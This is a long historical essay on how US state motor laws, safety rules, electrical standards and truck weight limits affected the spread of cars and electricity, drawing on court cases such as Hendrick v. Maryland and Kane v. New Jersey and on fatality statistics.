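Florida Memory's *Early Auto Registrations, 1905-1917* reprints Florida's act in full. Most of the duties the act placed on drivers concerned horses. A driver had to stop if anyone with a restive horse raised a hand, and turn off the engine if asked. He also had to slow to walking pace at every crossroads. A second offence could bring thirty days in jail. Anyone who obeyed the act to the letter would have travelled slowly, though a horse would not have been much faster.

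The speed and equipment rules differed widely but seldom conflicted. A cautious driver could satisfy all of them by keeping to the lowest speed limit and carrying two front lamps, a rear lamp and a horn. Caution did not help with registration, because each state required its own document and fee, and sometimes its own plate.

### One car, three states

In 1909, a New Yorker who owned a 30-horsepower car might have driven it himself about a hundred miles to Philadelphia. In New York, he would have paid $2 once to register the car and displayed its number.

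In New Jersey, the New York motorist had to register his car again. The fee depended on horsepower and was $10 for his car. He also needed a New Jersey driver's licence, which required an examination and cost another $4. Both expired on December 31, regardless of when he had bought them. He also had to sign a document making New Jersey's secretary of state his agent for lawsuits, so that anyone he injured there could sue him without going to New York.

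Pennsylvania's 1905 act licensed drivers rather than cars. Drivers had to get a licence from the state highway department, display their own number on the front and back of whatever car they were driving, and remove the plates of every other state. Philadelphia also required a city licence and tag, and a Pennsylvania court had ruled that the state law did not displace the city's rules.

That makes five registrations and licences, one power of attorney and at least $16 in fees, not counting Pennsylvania's and Philadelphia's charges. Fees were lower for ordinary cars. A Model T had about 20 horsepower, so its owner would have paid $2 in New York and $7 in New Jersey, or roughly 1 percent of the car's price. Collecting the papers probably deterred motorists more than the fees did.

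In 1910, Maryland let visitors in free for short stays if they carried a special tag, but their cars had to show their home state number "and none other". Pennsylvania's 1905 act had required visitors to remove their home state number. A driver could comply with both acts by changing plates at the border. Some New Yorkers who often went to New Jersey used plates with a New York number on one side and a New Jersey number on the other, according to the Vanderbilt Cup Races' *The History of New York Registration, Licensing and License Plates*.

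Some drivers ignored the rules. Mahwah Museum's *This Day in History* (1910) reprints an October 1910 letter from a resident of Mahwah, a New Jersey town on the New York border, who complained that hardly a day passed without a car going through with only a New York tag. He pointed out that New York could stop New Jersey cars that had no New York licence, and asked, "Can't we do the same?" New Jersey's law already allowed this. One letter from one town cannot show how common evasion was, but it suggests that casual visitors did less than the law required.

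### Two famous stories

In 1894 Vermont passed a law requiring owners of steam-driven vehicles to send someone ahead to warn people with horses. Popular histories often describe it as making every motorist send a person ahead with a red flag, one of two absurd cases they use to illustrate early motor law. Popular accounts say the state repealed it about two years later. It can hardly have slowed the adoption of cars, since the Duryea brothers had built the first American petrol car only in 1893 and hardly anyone owned a car before 1900. Britain's better-known law of the same type lasted much longer.

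The other story is that Pennsylvania's legislators passed a bill in 1896 ordering any driver who met livestock to take his car apart and hide the pieces in the bushes, and that the governor vetoed it. This story is unreliable. Under the state constitution of 1874, the legislature held regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so it had none in 1896. The bill was most likely a joke that someone later mistook for fact.

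Legislators sometimes put jokes in the statutes themselves. Kansas's 1903 motor law contains a mock exemption for any "political chauffeur" driving an "automobilious band-wagon", as long as he trailed ten to twenty ropes behind it for the politically dead. Huddy reprinted the passage with delight.

### The campaign for a federal licence

Motorists who held plates from several states looked to Congress for a remedy. The American Automobile Association, founded in 1902, wanted federal registration to replace state registration, and so did the carmakers' National Automobile Chamber of Commerce after 1913. In 1908 the Automobile Club of Pittsburg petitioned the House of Representatives in favor of H.R. 428, a bill to give automobile tourists a national licence, and Yale University's automobile club asked for national regulation (Congressional Record, 1908). Representative Cocks of New York, who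 said he had helped to write the state's motor law, also had a federal licence bill before a House committee.

The motorists were not trying to escape regulation. A newspaper item headed *Regulation of Automobiles by a Federal Law* reports that Colgate Hoyt of the Automobile Club of America wanted Congress to regulate automobiles under its power over interstate commerce. He proposed a rigid examination for chauffeurs and a licence card with the holder's photograph and signature. These requirements were stricter than those in most states, and Alabama required no licence.

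Congress passed none of these bills. Its one early rule for motorists had made a poor case for federal control, because a small mistake in it applied to steam ferries nationwide and took four years to fix. A 1901 act let steam ferries carry cars with petrol in the tank only if the driver put out any fire before boarding. A federal court then held that the spark in a running petrol engine counted as a fire, so a ferry broke the law whenever a petrol car drove aboard under its own power. Read literally, the act required someone to push or tow every petrol car on to the boat. Congress corrected this in 1905 by letting drivers stop the engine just after boarding.

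### Reciprocity

The states solved most of the registration problem by agreeing to recognize each other's registrations. This reciprocity was easy to offer because it required no new agency or common rulebook, and each state kept its own law for its residents.

Florida's first motor act, in 1905, exempted visiting motorists from registration for thirty days. New York's law, as Huddy printed it in 1909, exempted visitors who had registered in their own state. The exemption covered only American states, territories and federal districts, so Canadians did not qualify. By 1910 New York exempted only cars from states that did the same for New Yorkers. This gave neighbouring states a reason to offer the exemption, because their own residents would otherwise have to pay when they drove to New York.

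At least eight states offered no reciprocity in 1907. In 1910, 15 states had reciprocity with New York, but New Jersey, Massachusetts and 17 others still did not grant it in full. Thousands of New Yorkers with summer homes on the Jersey coast had to register for a full year in both states.

New Jersey had some reason to hold out against free entry for out-of-state motorists. It lay between New York and Philadelphia, so it got a lot of through traffic, and it spent its motor fees on repairing improved roads. Free entry would have left its residents to pay for the wear caused by visitors. The burden of this policy fell mostly on people who could not vote in New Jersey. The patchwork argument is strongest here, because a state has little reason to care about a burden on outsiders. But New Jersey adopted reciprocity some time before the end of 1916, without any order from Congress or a court.

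Maryland's 1910 act let its governor make reciprocal agreements with other states, and the legislature repeated this authority in 1916 (Maryland State Archives, *Session Laws, 1916*). Eventually every state accepted some form of reciprocity. By 1920 state highway officials and carmakers were also proposing a common text for state traffic laws.

### Hendrick and Kane

Two drivers asked the courts to end the patchwork of state motor laws before the states had finished doing so. On July 27, 1910, less than four weeks after Maryland's motor law took effect, John Hendrick drove from his office in Washington, D.C., into Prince George's County, Maryland. An officer arrested him because he had no Maryland registration, and a justice of the peace fined him $15.

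Hendrick's lawyers argued under the dormant Commerce Clause that driving from one state into another was interstate commerce and needed a single national rule. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this in January 1915. *Hendrick v. Maryland* held that "in the absence of national legislation" a state could require registration and driving licences for every car on its roads, including those from other states. The justices cited the danger of cars and the damage they did to roads that the state had built at great expense. A state could charge drivers for using those roads if the fees were reasonable and followed a uniform standard, such as horsepower.

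One of Hendrick's strong complaints was that Maryland gave free visits to residents of other states but not to residents of the District of Columbia, where he lived. The Court declined to decide whether this was unfair, because he had not shown that he had registered at home or asked Maryland for a visitor's tag.

Kane's case raised a harder question because he was only passing through New Jersey, on his way from New York to Pennsylvania, when he was arrested. He had a New Jersey driver's licence but had not registered the car there or appointed the secretary of state as his agent, and the court fined him $5. The fine was no more than the fee he had failed to pay, unless his car was in the smallest class.

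In *Kane v. New Jersey* (1916), Justice Brandeis wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that driving through a state was no different from driving into it. New Jersey could make visitors appoint an agent to accept legal papers, because the threat of a lawsuit encouraged careful driving and residents were already open to such suits. A visitor who paid a full year's fee for a single trip suffered a "relative hardship", but a resident who drove one day a year paid the same fee. Brandeis wrote that reciprocity between states had become common and was convenient for owners, but that the Constitution did not require it.

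The Court was far more tolerant of state motor laws than it would be in 1945 of Arizona's limit on train length, which forced railroads to break up their trains. By contrast, motorists could comply with New Jersey's law by filling in forms. The Court also made clear that Congress could override state motor laws. After 1916, motorists therefore had to seek relief from Congress or the states, and the states were already providing it.

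### Did the laws reduce car ownership?

Economists have published several estimates of how state commissions affected electricity, but there seems to be no comparable study of the early motor laws. The research on the Model T leaves out registration and speed laws.

The federal registration tables cannot fill the gap for the years that matter most. The Federal Highway Administration lists 2,720 cars for Connecticut and 1,360 for Colorado in 1907, a ratio of exactly two. In 1909 it lists 6,260 and 3,130, the same ratio, and the ratio stays between 2.00 and 2.01 in every year from 1907 to 1911. Real sales in two states so far apart would not have stayed in such a constant ratio. Whoever compiled the series evidently gave each state a nearly fixed share of an estimated national total, so the figures would not reflect any effect of a state's law on its own car ownership.

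From about 1914, the numbers look more like real counts. The table below compares Connecticut and California, which regulated early or strictly, with Alabama and Arkansas, which regulated late or lightly. Connecticut had the first speed limits, and California's courts let a county forbid night driving. Alabama had no driving licence in 1910, and Arkansas regulated late. The last column divides each state's 1920 Census population by its registered cars.

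| | Cars, 1914 | Cars, 1920 | Growth per year | People per car, 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 26,145 | 95,123 | 24% | 14.5 |
| California | 120,504 | 490,323 | 26% | 7.0 |
| Alabama | 8,557 | 61,941 | 39% | 37.9 |
| Arkansas | 5,602 | 55,082 | 46% | 31.8 |
| United States | 1,664,003 | 8,131,522 | 30% | 13.0 |

The number of cars grew faster in the two lax states, Alabama and Arkansas, as opponents of state rules would predict. But both started with very few cars and still had far fewer per person in 1920. California had a car for every seven people, nearly twice the national rate, despite Marin County's ban on night driving. Connecticut is harder for defenders of state rules to explain, because its share of the country's cars fell from 1.6 percent in 1914 to 1.2 percent in 1920. This was probably because farmers in more rural states were rushing to buy cars.

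The year 1914 is also a poor starting point, because most states had registration laws by then and strict and lax states had become much more alike. The laws differed most in earlier years, when vehicle counts were unreliable. Even the 1914 figures have oddities. California's total rose only 3 percent from 1913, while the country's rose 40 percent, which suggests that California's 1913 estimate was too high.

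The size of the fees is a better guide to their effect than the growth rates. North Dakota's 1920 registration fee, based on price, horsepower and weight, was $7.86 for a new Model T, a little under 2 percent of the car's price. A yearly fee of that size must have put off some buyers, and city wheel taxes of $10 to $20 would have put off more, but both were small compared with the fall in the car's price since 1908.

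North Dakota also passed a law that could have kept out sellers, requiring any company that sold cars in the state from 1919 to keep at least one depot of spare parts there. The depot was a fixed cost, the F in the patchwork argument. Ford could easily afford one in Fargo, but a small manufacturer that sold a dozen cars a year in the state might have stopped selling there. Farmers had good reason to want the law, because a car they couldn't get parts for was useless to them. The law also came late, when North Dakotans already owned tens of thousands of cars.

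Most early buyers dealt with only one state's rules. A farmer who drove to the nearest town and back paid one fee and displayed one number. Differences between state laws burdened people who crossed borders, especially around New York and Philadelphia, where owners were richer than most and had clubs that complained on their behalf. A useful study would compare car ownership in counties on either side of a state line before and after one state changed its law, using the original registration books instead of the federal estimates.

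## Whether state rules made roads and wiring safer

Legislators defended most early motor laws as protection against dangerous drivers. If those laws saved many lives, they might have justified a somewhat slower spread of cars. Driving became much safer per mile while the states wrote the rules, but better roads, better cars and more experienced drivers could explain most of the improvement. The best evidence that state rules saved lives on the road comes from the seat-belt laws of the 1980s, passed after a federal rule had put belts in every new car.

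### Two death rates

Crashes killed 13,253 people in 1921 and 50,894 in 1966, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The table's last column gives deaths relative to population.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.1 | 12.2 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
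| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.0 | 29.4 |
| 1943 | 22,727 | 10.9 | 16.6 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.2 | 21.8 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.9 | 19.8 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 | 25.9 |

The two rates differ because Americans drove more and more:

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per person

Americans drove about 500 miles per person in 1921 and about 4,700 in 1966. Deaths per mile fell 77 percent over that period, but because people drove so much more, an American was about twice as likely to die in a crash in 1966 as in 1921.

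Deaths per mile is a better measure than deaths per person of whether a rule made driving safer, because a law that only kept people from buying cars would lower deaths per person without making any driver more careful.

Both rates are rough for the early years. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* treats 1923 as the first year with an estimate of miles driven. It puts that year's rate at 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, while the federal table has 21.02. The death counts are also imperfect, because the national death registration system did not cover every state until 1933.

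*American society keeps a lid on the number of deaths from guns* (2024) interprets the rate of road deaths per head as a kind of equilibrium, which has moved up and down around one level since the mid-1920s despite changes in cars, laws and public awareness. If so, state rules could have made little difference to road deaths. But the rate was not very steady, since it fell from 29.4 in 1937 to 16.6 in 1943. The wartime drop came mainly from less driving, which fell by 38 percent between 1941 and 1943, when the government rationed petrol and tyres. Deaths per mile fell by less than 5 percent over the same period.

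### Licences and driving tests

States were slow to test drivers' ability. The table below counts the 48 states of the time, using dates from the federal list *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997).

| By the end of | States requiring a driver's licence | States requiring a driving test |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 10 | 2 |
| 1920 | 14 | 6 |
| 1930 | 22 | 13 |
| 1940 | 44 | 33 |
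| 1950 | 47 | 42 |

Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903 but did not test them until 1952. Some states started with paid drivers. Massachusetts tested chauffeurs from 1907 and other drivers from 1920. New York licensed chauffeurs in 1910, all drivers in New York City in 1917 and everyone else in 1924. South Dakota was the last state to require licences, in 1954, and the last to require tests, in 1959. Some of these dates may be a few years out, since the list they come from puts New Jersey's first test in 1913, although the state's law already called for an examination in 1909.

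Economists can use staggered dates like these to estimate the effect of a law, but no published study seems to have used them to estimate lives saved. The national figures give little support to a large effect. Deaths per mile fell by 37 percent between 1921 and 1930, when only seven states introduced tests, and by 28 percent between 1930 and 1940, when twenty did. The comparison is crude, partly because the seven included New York, Pennsylvania and California, which had a large share of the country's drivers.

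Driver tests don't explain the size of the drop in deaths per mile in the late 1930s. Thirteen states introduced tests between 1936 and 1939, and the death rate fell by 24 percent over those years, but most of that drop came in 1938, during a recession. Tests mainly affected people applying for their first licence, and one year's new drivers were too few to change the national rate that much.

Several other things were making driving safer at the same time:

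- Highway departments paved, widened and straightened roads.
- Manufacturers put brakes on all four wheels instead of two.
- Cities installed traffic lights, which reduced collisions at crossings.
- Drivers gained experience. Registrations grew by 41 percent in 1915, so nearly three in ten vehicles were additions to the previous year's total, and many of their drivers must have been beginners. In 1930 registrations hardly grew at all.

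As more states counted deaths properly, the recorded toll would probably have risen even if the roads had been no more dangerous.

A good study would compare deaths per gallon of petrol in the thirteen states that introduced driving tests in the late 1930s with those in the fifteen that had none by 1940. The closest modern equivalent is *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic*, which examined the laws that most states introduced from the mid-1990s to place temporary restrictions on new young drivers, such as keeping them off the road at night. It found that the laws cut deaths among 15- to 17-year-olds by at least 5.6 percent. That makes it plausible that licensing rules saved some lives in the 1930s, although an early driving test might have taken only a few minutes, while a graduated licence restricts teenagers for months.

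### Compulsory insurance in Massachusetts

On January 1, 1927, Massachusetts began refusing to register any car whose owner had no liability insurance. The policy had to cover injuries to other people on the state's public roads, up to $5,000 for one person and $10,000 for one accident. The law was meant to ensure that drivers could pay the people they hurt, but opponents feared it would make the roads more dangerous. A few years earlier, a state commission had declined to recommend compulsory insurance, partly because it might increase the number of injuries. Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

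In 1936, Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* tested the fear by comparing changes in deaths per gallon of petrol between 1926 and 1935. The rate fell by 32 percent in Massachusetts, 25 percent in the other five New England states combined, and 28 percent in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania combined. If Massachusetts had only matched its New England neighbours, its 1935 rate would have been about 10 percent higher. Blanchard concluded that the law had no discernible effect on fatal accidents. That is a fair reading, because the comparison has only one state with the law and only two years of data, and a difference of a few points could easily have come from better roads or chance.

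Insurance claims seemed to show a worse result, with Massachusetts drivers facing about twice as many claims per insured car as drivers elsewhere by 1934. Blanchard thought the law was probably responsible for much of the increase, but more claims did not necessarily mean more accidents. Everyone in the state, including lawyers and doctors, knew that every car was insured, and some people invented injuries to get paid for a dented fender, damage the compulsory policy did not cover.

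In 1929 The Harvard Crimson's *Give the Little Car a Break* argued for replacing the law with one like New Hampshire's, which required no insurance but kept drivers who caused accidents off the road until they paid the damages. According to the editorial, New Hampshire had 20 percent more registrations and 22 percent fewer deaths. But a small state's death count varies too much from year to year to prove much. If a state averages 100 deaths a year, chance alone will often move the count by ten or more.

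Newer evidence suggests that insurance rules affect driving. NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* summarises a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, who found that "no-fault" laws, which limit an injured person's right to sue the other driver, raise traffic deaths by about 10 percent. The Massachusetts law of 1927 did not limit that right, so careless drivers could still be sued, and the law probably affected driving less.

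The law's cost is easier to see than its effect on safety. In Boston, the yearly premium for the class of car with the lowest rates was $41 in 1926, before the law required insurance, $31 in 1927, and $65 in 1935. Some owners would have bought insurance anyway. For the rest, the premium was a much bigger expense than the few dollars most states charged to register a car, and more likely to make them give up driving.

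### Shocks and wiring fires

Electricity killed far fewer people than cars did. Around 1970, when nearly every home had it, electric current killed a little over a thousand Americans a year, about one for every fifty who died on the roads.

Early on, though, fear of electricity led to a safety rule that interrupted its spread. In 1884 New York's legislature ordered companies in the largest cities to bury their wires, and the companies delayed. In October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks died on live wires above a crowded Manhattan street. When a court let the city act that December, workmen cut down wires that officials judged dangerous, and many streets went dark for a time. The interruption was local and brief, and buried cables then removed the hazard that had killed Feeks. Worry about crashes caused no comparable interruption in the spread of cars. Registrations grew about thirtyfold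 between 1905 and 1915, although driving was probably more dangerous per mile in those years than at any time since 1920.

Fire insurers had the most direct reason to inspect wiring, because they paid for the damage. By the count usually cited, insurers of New England textile mills found 23 electrical fires in 65 mills that had installed electric light in the early 1880s. Insurers began to require safe wiring for coverage. Cities hired inspectors too, and most states left the work to them.

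Insurers' inspections probably protected buildings better than people. An insurer lost money when a house burned down but not when a tenant got a shock from a faulty switch, so its inspectors had more reason to look for overheated wires than for shock hazards. Farmhouses outside city limits often had no public inspector.

Fire records are a poor guide to how much inspection helped. Investigators tend to blame wiring when they find no other cause, and a fire that starts elsewhere can damage a wire and make it look like the cause. Houses that passed inspection were also more likely to be new and close to a fire station, so they would have had fewer serious fires even without inspection.

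Any estimate also has to include the dangers that electricity replaced. Oil lamps tipped over, and gas leaked and suffocated people in their sleep. A strict wiring rule could prevent fires in homes that had electricity but still lead to more deaths if it kept other families using lamps for longer. It could also save lives overall if it persuaded nervous families to switch. Counts of wiring fires alone don't show which effect was larger.

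### What the states left to Congress

State motor laws dealt mainly with drivers. They required lamps, horns and brakes, which help prevent crashes, but for decades they included few rules to protect people inside a car during a crash. A rigid steering column could kill a driver in a collision he might otherwise have survived.

Robertson (1977) notes in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* that state laws were the first to require seat belts. Wisconsin acted first, requiring them in the front seats of 1962 models, and manufacturers soon fitted them as standard. But a belt is cheap and can be bolted into an existing design. A steering column that collapses safely requires the manufacturer to redesign part of the car, and no company would want to do that differently for each state.

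Congress took over the regulation of vehicle design in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry's safety record. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act authorised federal standards for new cars, and the Highway Safety Act created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the early requirements included seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windshield that resisted penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel.

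CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the federal public health agency, calls the results "rapid" and notes that death rates were falling by both measures by 1970. That overstates the speed. There were 25.9 deaths per 100,000 people in 1966 and 26.0 in 1973. The big drop came in 1974, when deaths fell by 16 percent although Americans drove only 2.5 percent less. Fuel was short that year, and Congress had pressed the states to adopt a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, so safer cars cannot explain the whole drop.

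### Peltzman's objection

Sam Peltzman, the economist who corrected Stigler and Friedland's figures on electricity, argued in 1975 that the new standards had saved no lives at all. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The argument depends on treating deaths per mile as the product of two probabilities:

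deaths per mile = chance of a crash per mile × chance that a crash kills

Padded dashboards and seat belts make drivers less likely to die in a crash. But this also gives drivers less reason to be careful, so they may drive faster and crash more often. Pedestrians and cyclists then face more crashes with no added protection.

Suppose 100 people die in road crashes in a year, 80 in cars and 20 outside them, and new equipment cuts the risk to people in cars by a fifth. If nobody drives differently, 64 people die in cars and 20 outside, a total of 84. If drivers respond by having 19 percent more crashes, about 76 die in cars and 24 outside, and the total is back to 100. Peltzman thought something like this had happened. Another of his 1975 works, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, described the evidence as broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks.

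Peltzman used the death rate's past relation to income and other influences to estimate what the rate would have been without the regulations, then compared that estimate with the actual rate. He recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016) that his research assistant could find no benefit. The weak point is the estimate, as a much simpler version of the calculation shows.

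The estimated effect of the standards depends on which earlier trend is projected forward. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by about 2.5 percent a year between 1947 and 1965. If that trend had continued, the rate in 1972 would have been 4.43, close to the actual rate of 4.41, which would mean the standards achieved almost nothing. But the rate rose by about 2.3 percent a year from 1961 to 1966. If that rise had continued, the 1972 rate would have been 6.29, or about 23,600 more deaths that year. Neither projection is obviously right. The children of the post-war baby boom began reaching driving age in 1962, which helps to explain the rise, and a forecast that ignores drivers' ages is likely to be wrong.

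Later studies mostly contradicted Peltzman. Robertson cited other researchers' findings that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, found some riskier driving in the national figures over time, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note on Peltzman's Theory of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and concluded that the safety laws had done much to reduce deaths, with little or no change in how people drove.

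Drivers may well drive a little less carefully in safer cars, but the case that this cancelled out the whole benefit is weak. The 1966 standards probably saved many lives, though the number is uncertain because each of these studies depends on a forecast of what would have happened without the standards.

Federal standards could require seat belts in cars but could not require people to wear them, and only about 11 percent did in 1981. States began requiring belt use in 1984, and by 1997 use had reached 68 percent. According to the CDC review, laws letting police stop a car solely because someone was not wearing a belt reduced death rates by between 13 and 46 percent. The top of that range is hard to believe, because a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of dying by only about 45 percent, and a law could achieve that full reduction only by raising belt use from zero to 100 percent. A rise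 from 11 to 68 percent would cut front-seat deaths by about 27 percent, provided the new belt wearers had been as likely to crash as everyone else.

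## Common standards, and the cost of differing truck laws

Electricity and cars could not spread across the country unless wiring, parts and road signs were much the same everywhere. While the two technologies were spreading, insurers, engineers and manufacturers wrote most of these standards, cities and states turned some into law, and Congress wrote almost none. Trucks were the main exception, because state limits on their size and weight differed widely for half a century. Those limits are the best historical case for the patchwork argument.

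### Wiring, current and plugs

By the mid-1890s American electricians worked under five competing wiring codes. In March 1896 insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies sent delegates to a conference in New York. The delegates compared the five codes with German and British rules and sent a draft to about 1,200 people for comment. The fire insurers' national board published the result in 1897 as the National Electrical Code. Agreement came about fifteen years after insurers issued their first wiring rules in the early 1880s.

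The National Electrical Code had no legal force of its own. Insurers enforced it by refusing to cover buildings that didn't comply, and cities and states then copied it into their own laws. City inspectors could then enforce it even on owners who had no insurance. But because adoption was local, a city could also keep different rules. Chicago kept its own code for more than a century and required metal pipe around house wiring, while most places allowed cheaper cable.

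Inspectors also needed to know whether a particular switch or cable was safe. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, went to Chicago in 1893 to check the wiring at the World's Fair for insurers. The next year he opened a testing laboratory with their money, and it became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. A manufacturer could send a product there once and sell it nearly everywhere, because most inspectors accepted the laboratory's label. In the patchwork formula, the manufacturer's testing cost was close to F instead of nF, without any legislative preemption.

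Agreement on the current itself took much longer. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, and the number of full cycles per second fixes how fast a motor turns:

speed in turns per minute = 120 × cycles per second ÷ number of magnetic poles

A four-pole motor runs at up to 1,800 revolutions a minute on 60-cycle current, 1,500 on 50-cycle and 750 on 25-cycle. Engineers at Westinghouse, an equipment maker, settled on 60 cycles around 1890. But the Niagara Falls power station opened in 1895 with 25, which suited heavy industrial machinery but made lamps flicker. Much of southern California used 50, and the main private utility there did not finish converting its customers to 60 until the late 1940s.

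State law did little to cause this delay. Commissions generally let companies choose their current, and households had no reason to care what current the next state used. Companies had a reason to agree on a standard only when they wanted to connect their networks.

The plug has a similar history. Most early homes had lamp sockets and no wall outlets, so the first appliances screwed into the socket like a bulb. In 1904 Harvey Hubbell, a Connecticut manufacturer, patented a plug that pulled out of a screw-in base. Rival makers went on selling plugs that did not fit each other's outlets, and some outlets had T-shaped slots to accept two types. The two flat parallel blades that Americans still use had become standard by about the early 1930s. Manufacturers had created the incompatibility that buyers put up with for a generation.

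### Car parts, traffic law and road signs

Most early carmakers bought their parts from suppliers, and each ordered its own sizes. The association that collected royalties on the Selden patent began work on common sizes, and the professional body later named the Society of Automotive Engineers took over the work in 1910. By the figures usually cited, its committees cut the types of lock washer from 800 to 16 and the sizes of steel tubing from 1,600 to a little over 200, mostly within a few years. The standards were voluntary, but standard parts were cheaper. They helped small firms most, since Ford was big enough to get low prices on parts of its own design.

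Where states did regulate parts, they could delay design changes. From 1940 nearly all new American cars used the same round sealed headlamp, which state officials had approved. In the 1950s manufacturers wanted to fit four smaller lamps and had to wait for legislatures to allow it. Some 1957 models had four lamps in some states and two in others. The delay was short, since most new cars had four lamps in 1958.

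Only legislatures could make traffic rules uniform. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called a national safety conference in 1924. The conference and a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft model laws produced the Uniform Vehicle Code in 1926. States could adopt all, part or none of it. Most eventually drew on it, but over decades and with amendments.

Standards for road signs came faster. Automobile clubs had put up many of the first signs, sometimes several sets along the same road. In the early 1920s highway officials from a group of Midwestern states agreed on shapes, including the eight-sided stop sign. State officials published a manual for rural roads in 1927, the safety conference published one for cities in 1930, and a joint committee merged the two in 1935.

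| Standard | Who wrote it | Who made it binding | Time to agreement | Effect of state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Electrical Code, 1897 | Insurers, engineers and the electrical trades | Insurers, then cities and states | About 15 years | Helped enforcement, but let some cities hold out |
| 60-cycle current | Manufacturers and power companies | Nobody | More than 50 years | Little |
| Household plug | Manufacturers | Nobody at first | About 25 years | Little |
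| Car parts, from 1910 | Society of Automotive Engineers | Nobody; standard parts cost less | A few years for common parts | Little, except for lamps |
| Uniform Vehicle Code, 1926 | Safety conference and state-appointed lawyers | State legislatures | Never complete | The only means of adoption, and the main obstacle |
| Road-sign manual, 1935 | State highway officials and the safety conference | State highway departments, later the federal government | About 12 years | Helped |

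Agreement came quickest where the people who had to follow a standard also wrote it and saved money by using it. It came slowly for electric current because utilities first had to replace expensive machinery, and for traffic laws because legislators lost nothing when theirs differed from a neighbouring state's. Both problems slowed agreement on truck limits, since states had already built roads and bridges of different strengths and the cost of a low limit fell largely on outsiders.

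### Truck limits in the 1930s

Maine, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Washington passed the first truck weight limits in 1913, according to a federal history, *Truck Size and Weight Limits*. They wanted to stop iron and solid rubber wheels from breaking up gravel roads. By 1933 every state had some limit on size or weight.

Three economists at the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) collected the results. Taylor, Burtis and Waugh (1939), in *Barriers to Internal Trade in Farm Products*, found that the heaviest loaded truck and trailer a state would allow ranged from 18,000 pounds in Kentucky and Tennessee to 120,000 in Rhode Island. Neighbours could be far apart:

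| Lower limit (pounds) | Higher limit next door (pounds) |
|---|---|
| Kentucky, 18,000 | Illinois, 72,000 |
| Connecticut, 40,000 | Rhode Island, 120,000 |
| Wyoming, 48,000 | Montana, 84,800 |

The longest legal truck combination was 30 feet in Kentucky and 85 feet in four other states, while Maryland and Massachusetts had no limit. The Uniform Vehicle Code recommended 45 feet, but the USDA economists thought its influence on truck limits had "hardly been striking". Width limits were nearly uniform at eight feet.

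Truckers could comply everywhere by meeting the strictest state's rule, but that was the expensive choice, because the lowest limit on a route set the load for the whole trip:

payload = lowest weight limit on the route − weight of the empty truck

A truck and trailer weighing 14,000 pounds empty could carry 26,000 pounds of fruit under a 40,000-pound limit, but only 4,000 pounds on a route through Kentucky, where the limit was 18,000 pounds. Kentucky's legislators were in effect setting freight costs for growers in Illinois and merchants in Georgia, who could not vote there.

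Growers did complain, and an Illinois official told Taylor and colleagues that the Kentucky and Tennessee limits had largely cut Illinois fruit growers off from southern markets. South Carolina passed a 20,000-pound limit in 1933. If Kentucky, Tennessee and South Carolina had all enforced their laws, trucks would have faced a barrier from the Atlantic to the Mississippi.

States differed so much on the colour of the small lamps that mark a truck's width that a driver sometimes had to break one state's law to obey another's. Congress fixed this part of the problem fairly easily with the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, under which the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal transport regulator, set equipment standards for interstate trucks. By September 1938, 14 states had adopted the same standards for trucks that never left the state.

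Enforcement at state borders delayed trucks. Kansas opened checkpoints on its main roads in 1934 to inspect trucks and collect taxes, and by 1939 it had 66 and Oklahoma had 58. Large trucking companies could clear their paperwork in advance, so the delays fell mostly on farmers and small operators. States also fought "border wars" over registration. In November 1932, after Pennsylvania began requiring out-of-state trucks to carry its licences, New Jersey inspectors stopped more than 200 Pennsylvania trucks in two hours.

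Taylor and colleagues believed that trade barriers of all kinds caused "substantial" losses, but they gave no total because the figures did not exist and collecting them would have been a "Gargantuan task". Much of their evidence comes from letters by officials and traders, who had more reason to report trouble than smooth trips. Enforcement was patchy, and South Carolina never enforced its limit.

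Trucking grew quickly even though states kept setting their own limits. USDA's *Highway Transportation Barriers* (1957) reports that intercity truck freight rose from 52.8 billion ton-miles in 1939 to 206.8 billion in 1953, about 10 percent a year. As with cars, this growth shows that the rules did not stop the technology, but it does not show that they were harmless.

### Who wanted low limits

Texas had the clearest case of a truck law written to benefit a competitor, the railroads. The state limited most trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo but allowed 14,000 if the truck was only going to or from the nearest railroad station. In one enforcement drive in 1938, officers near Mason, Texas, arrested 13 drivers, nearly all of them hauling fruit and vegetables, and made many of them dump the excess.

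Growers in the Rio Grande Valley formed a league to fight the law, and Time reported that the league once had 2,000 drivers out on bond. They lost in court, but in 1941 the legislature raised the limit to as much as 24,000 pounds, depending on the truck. Georgia, Tennessee, Indiana and North Dakota raised their limits in the same year.

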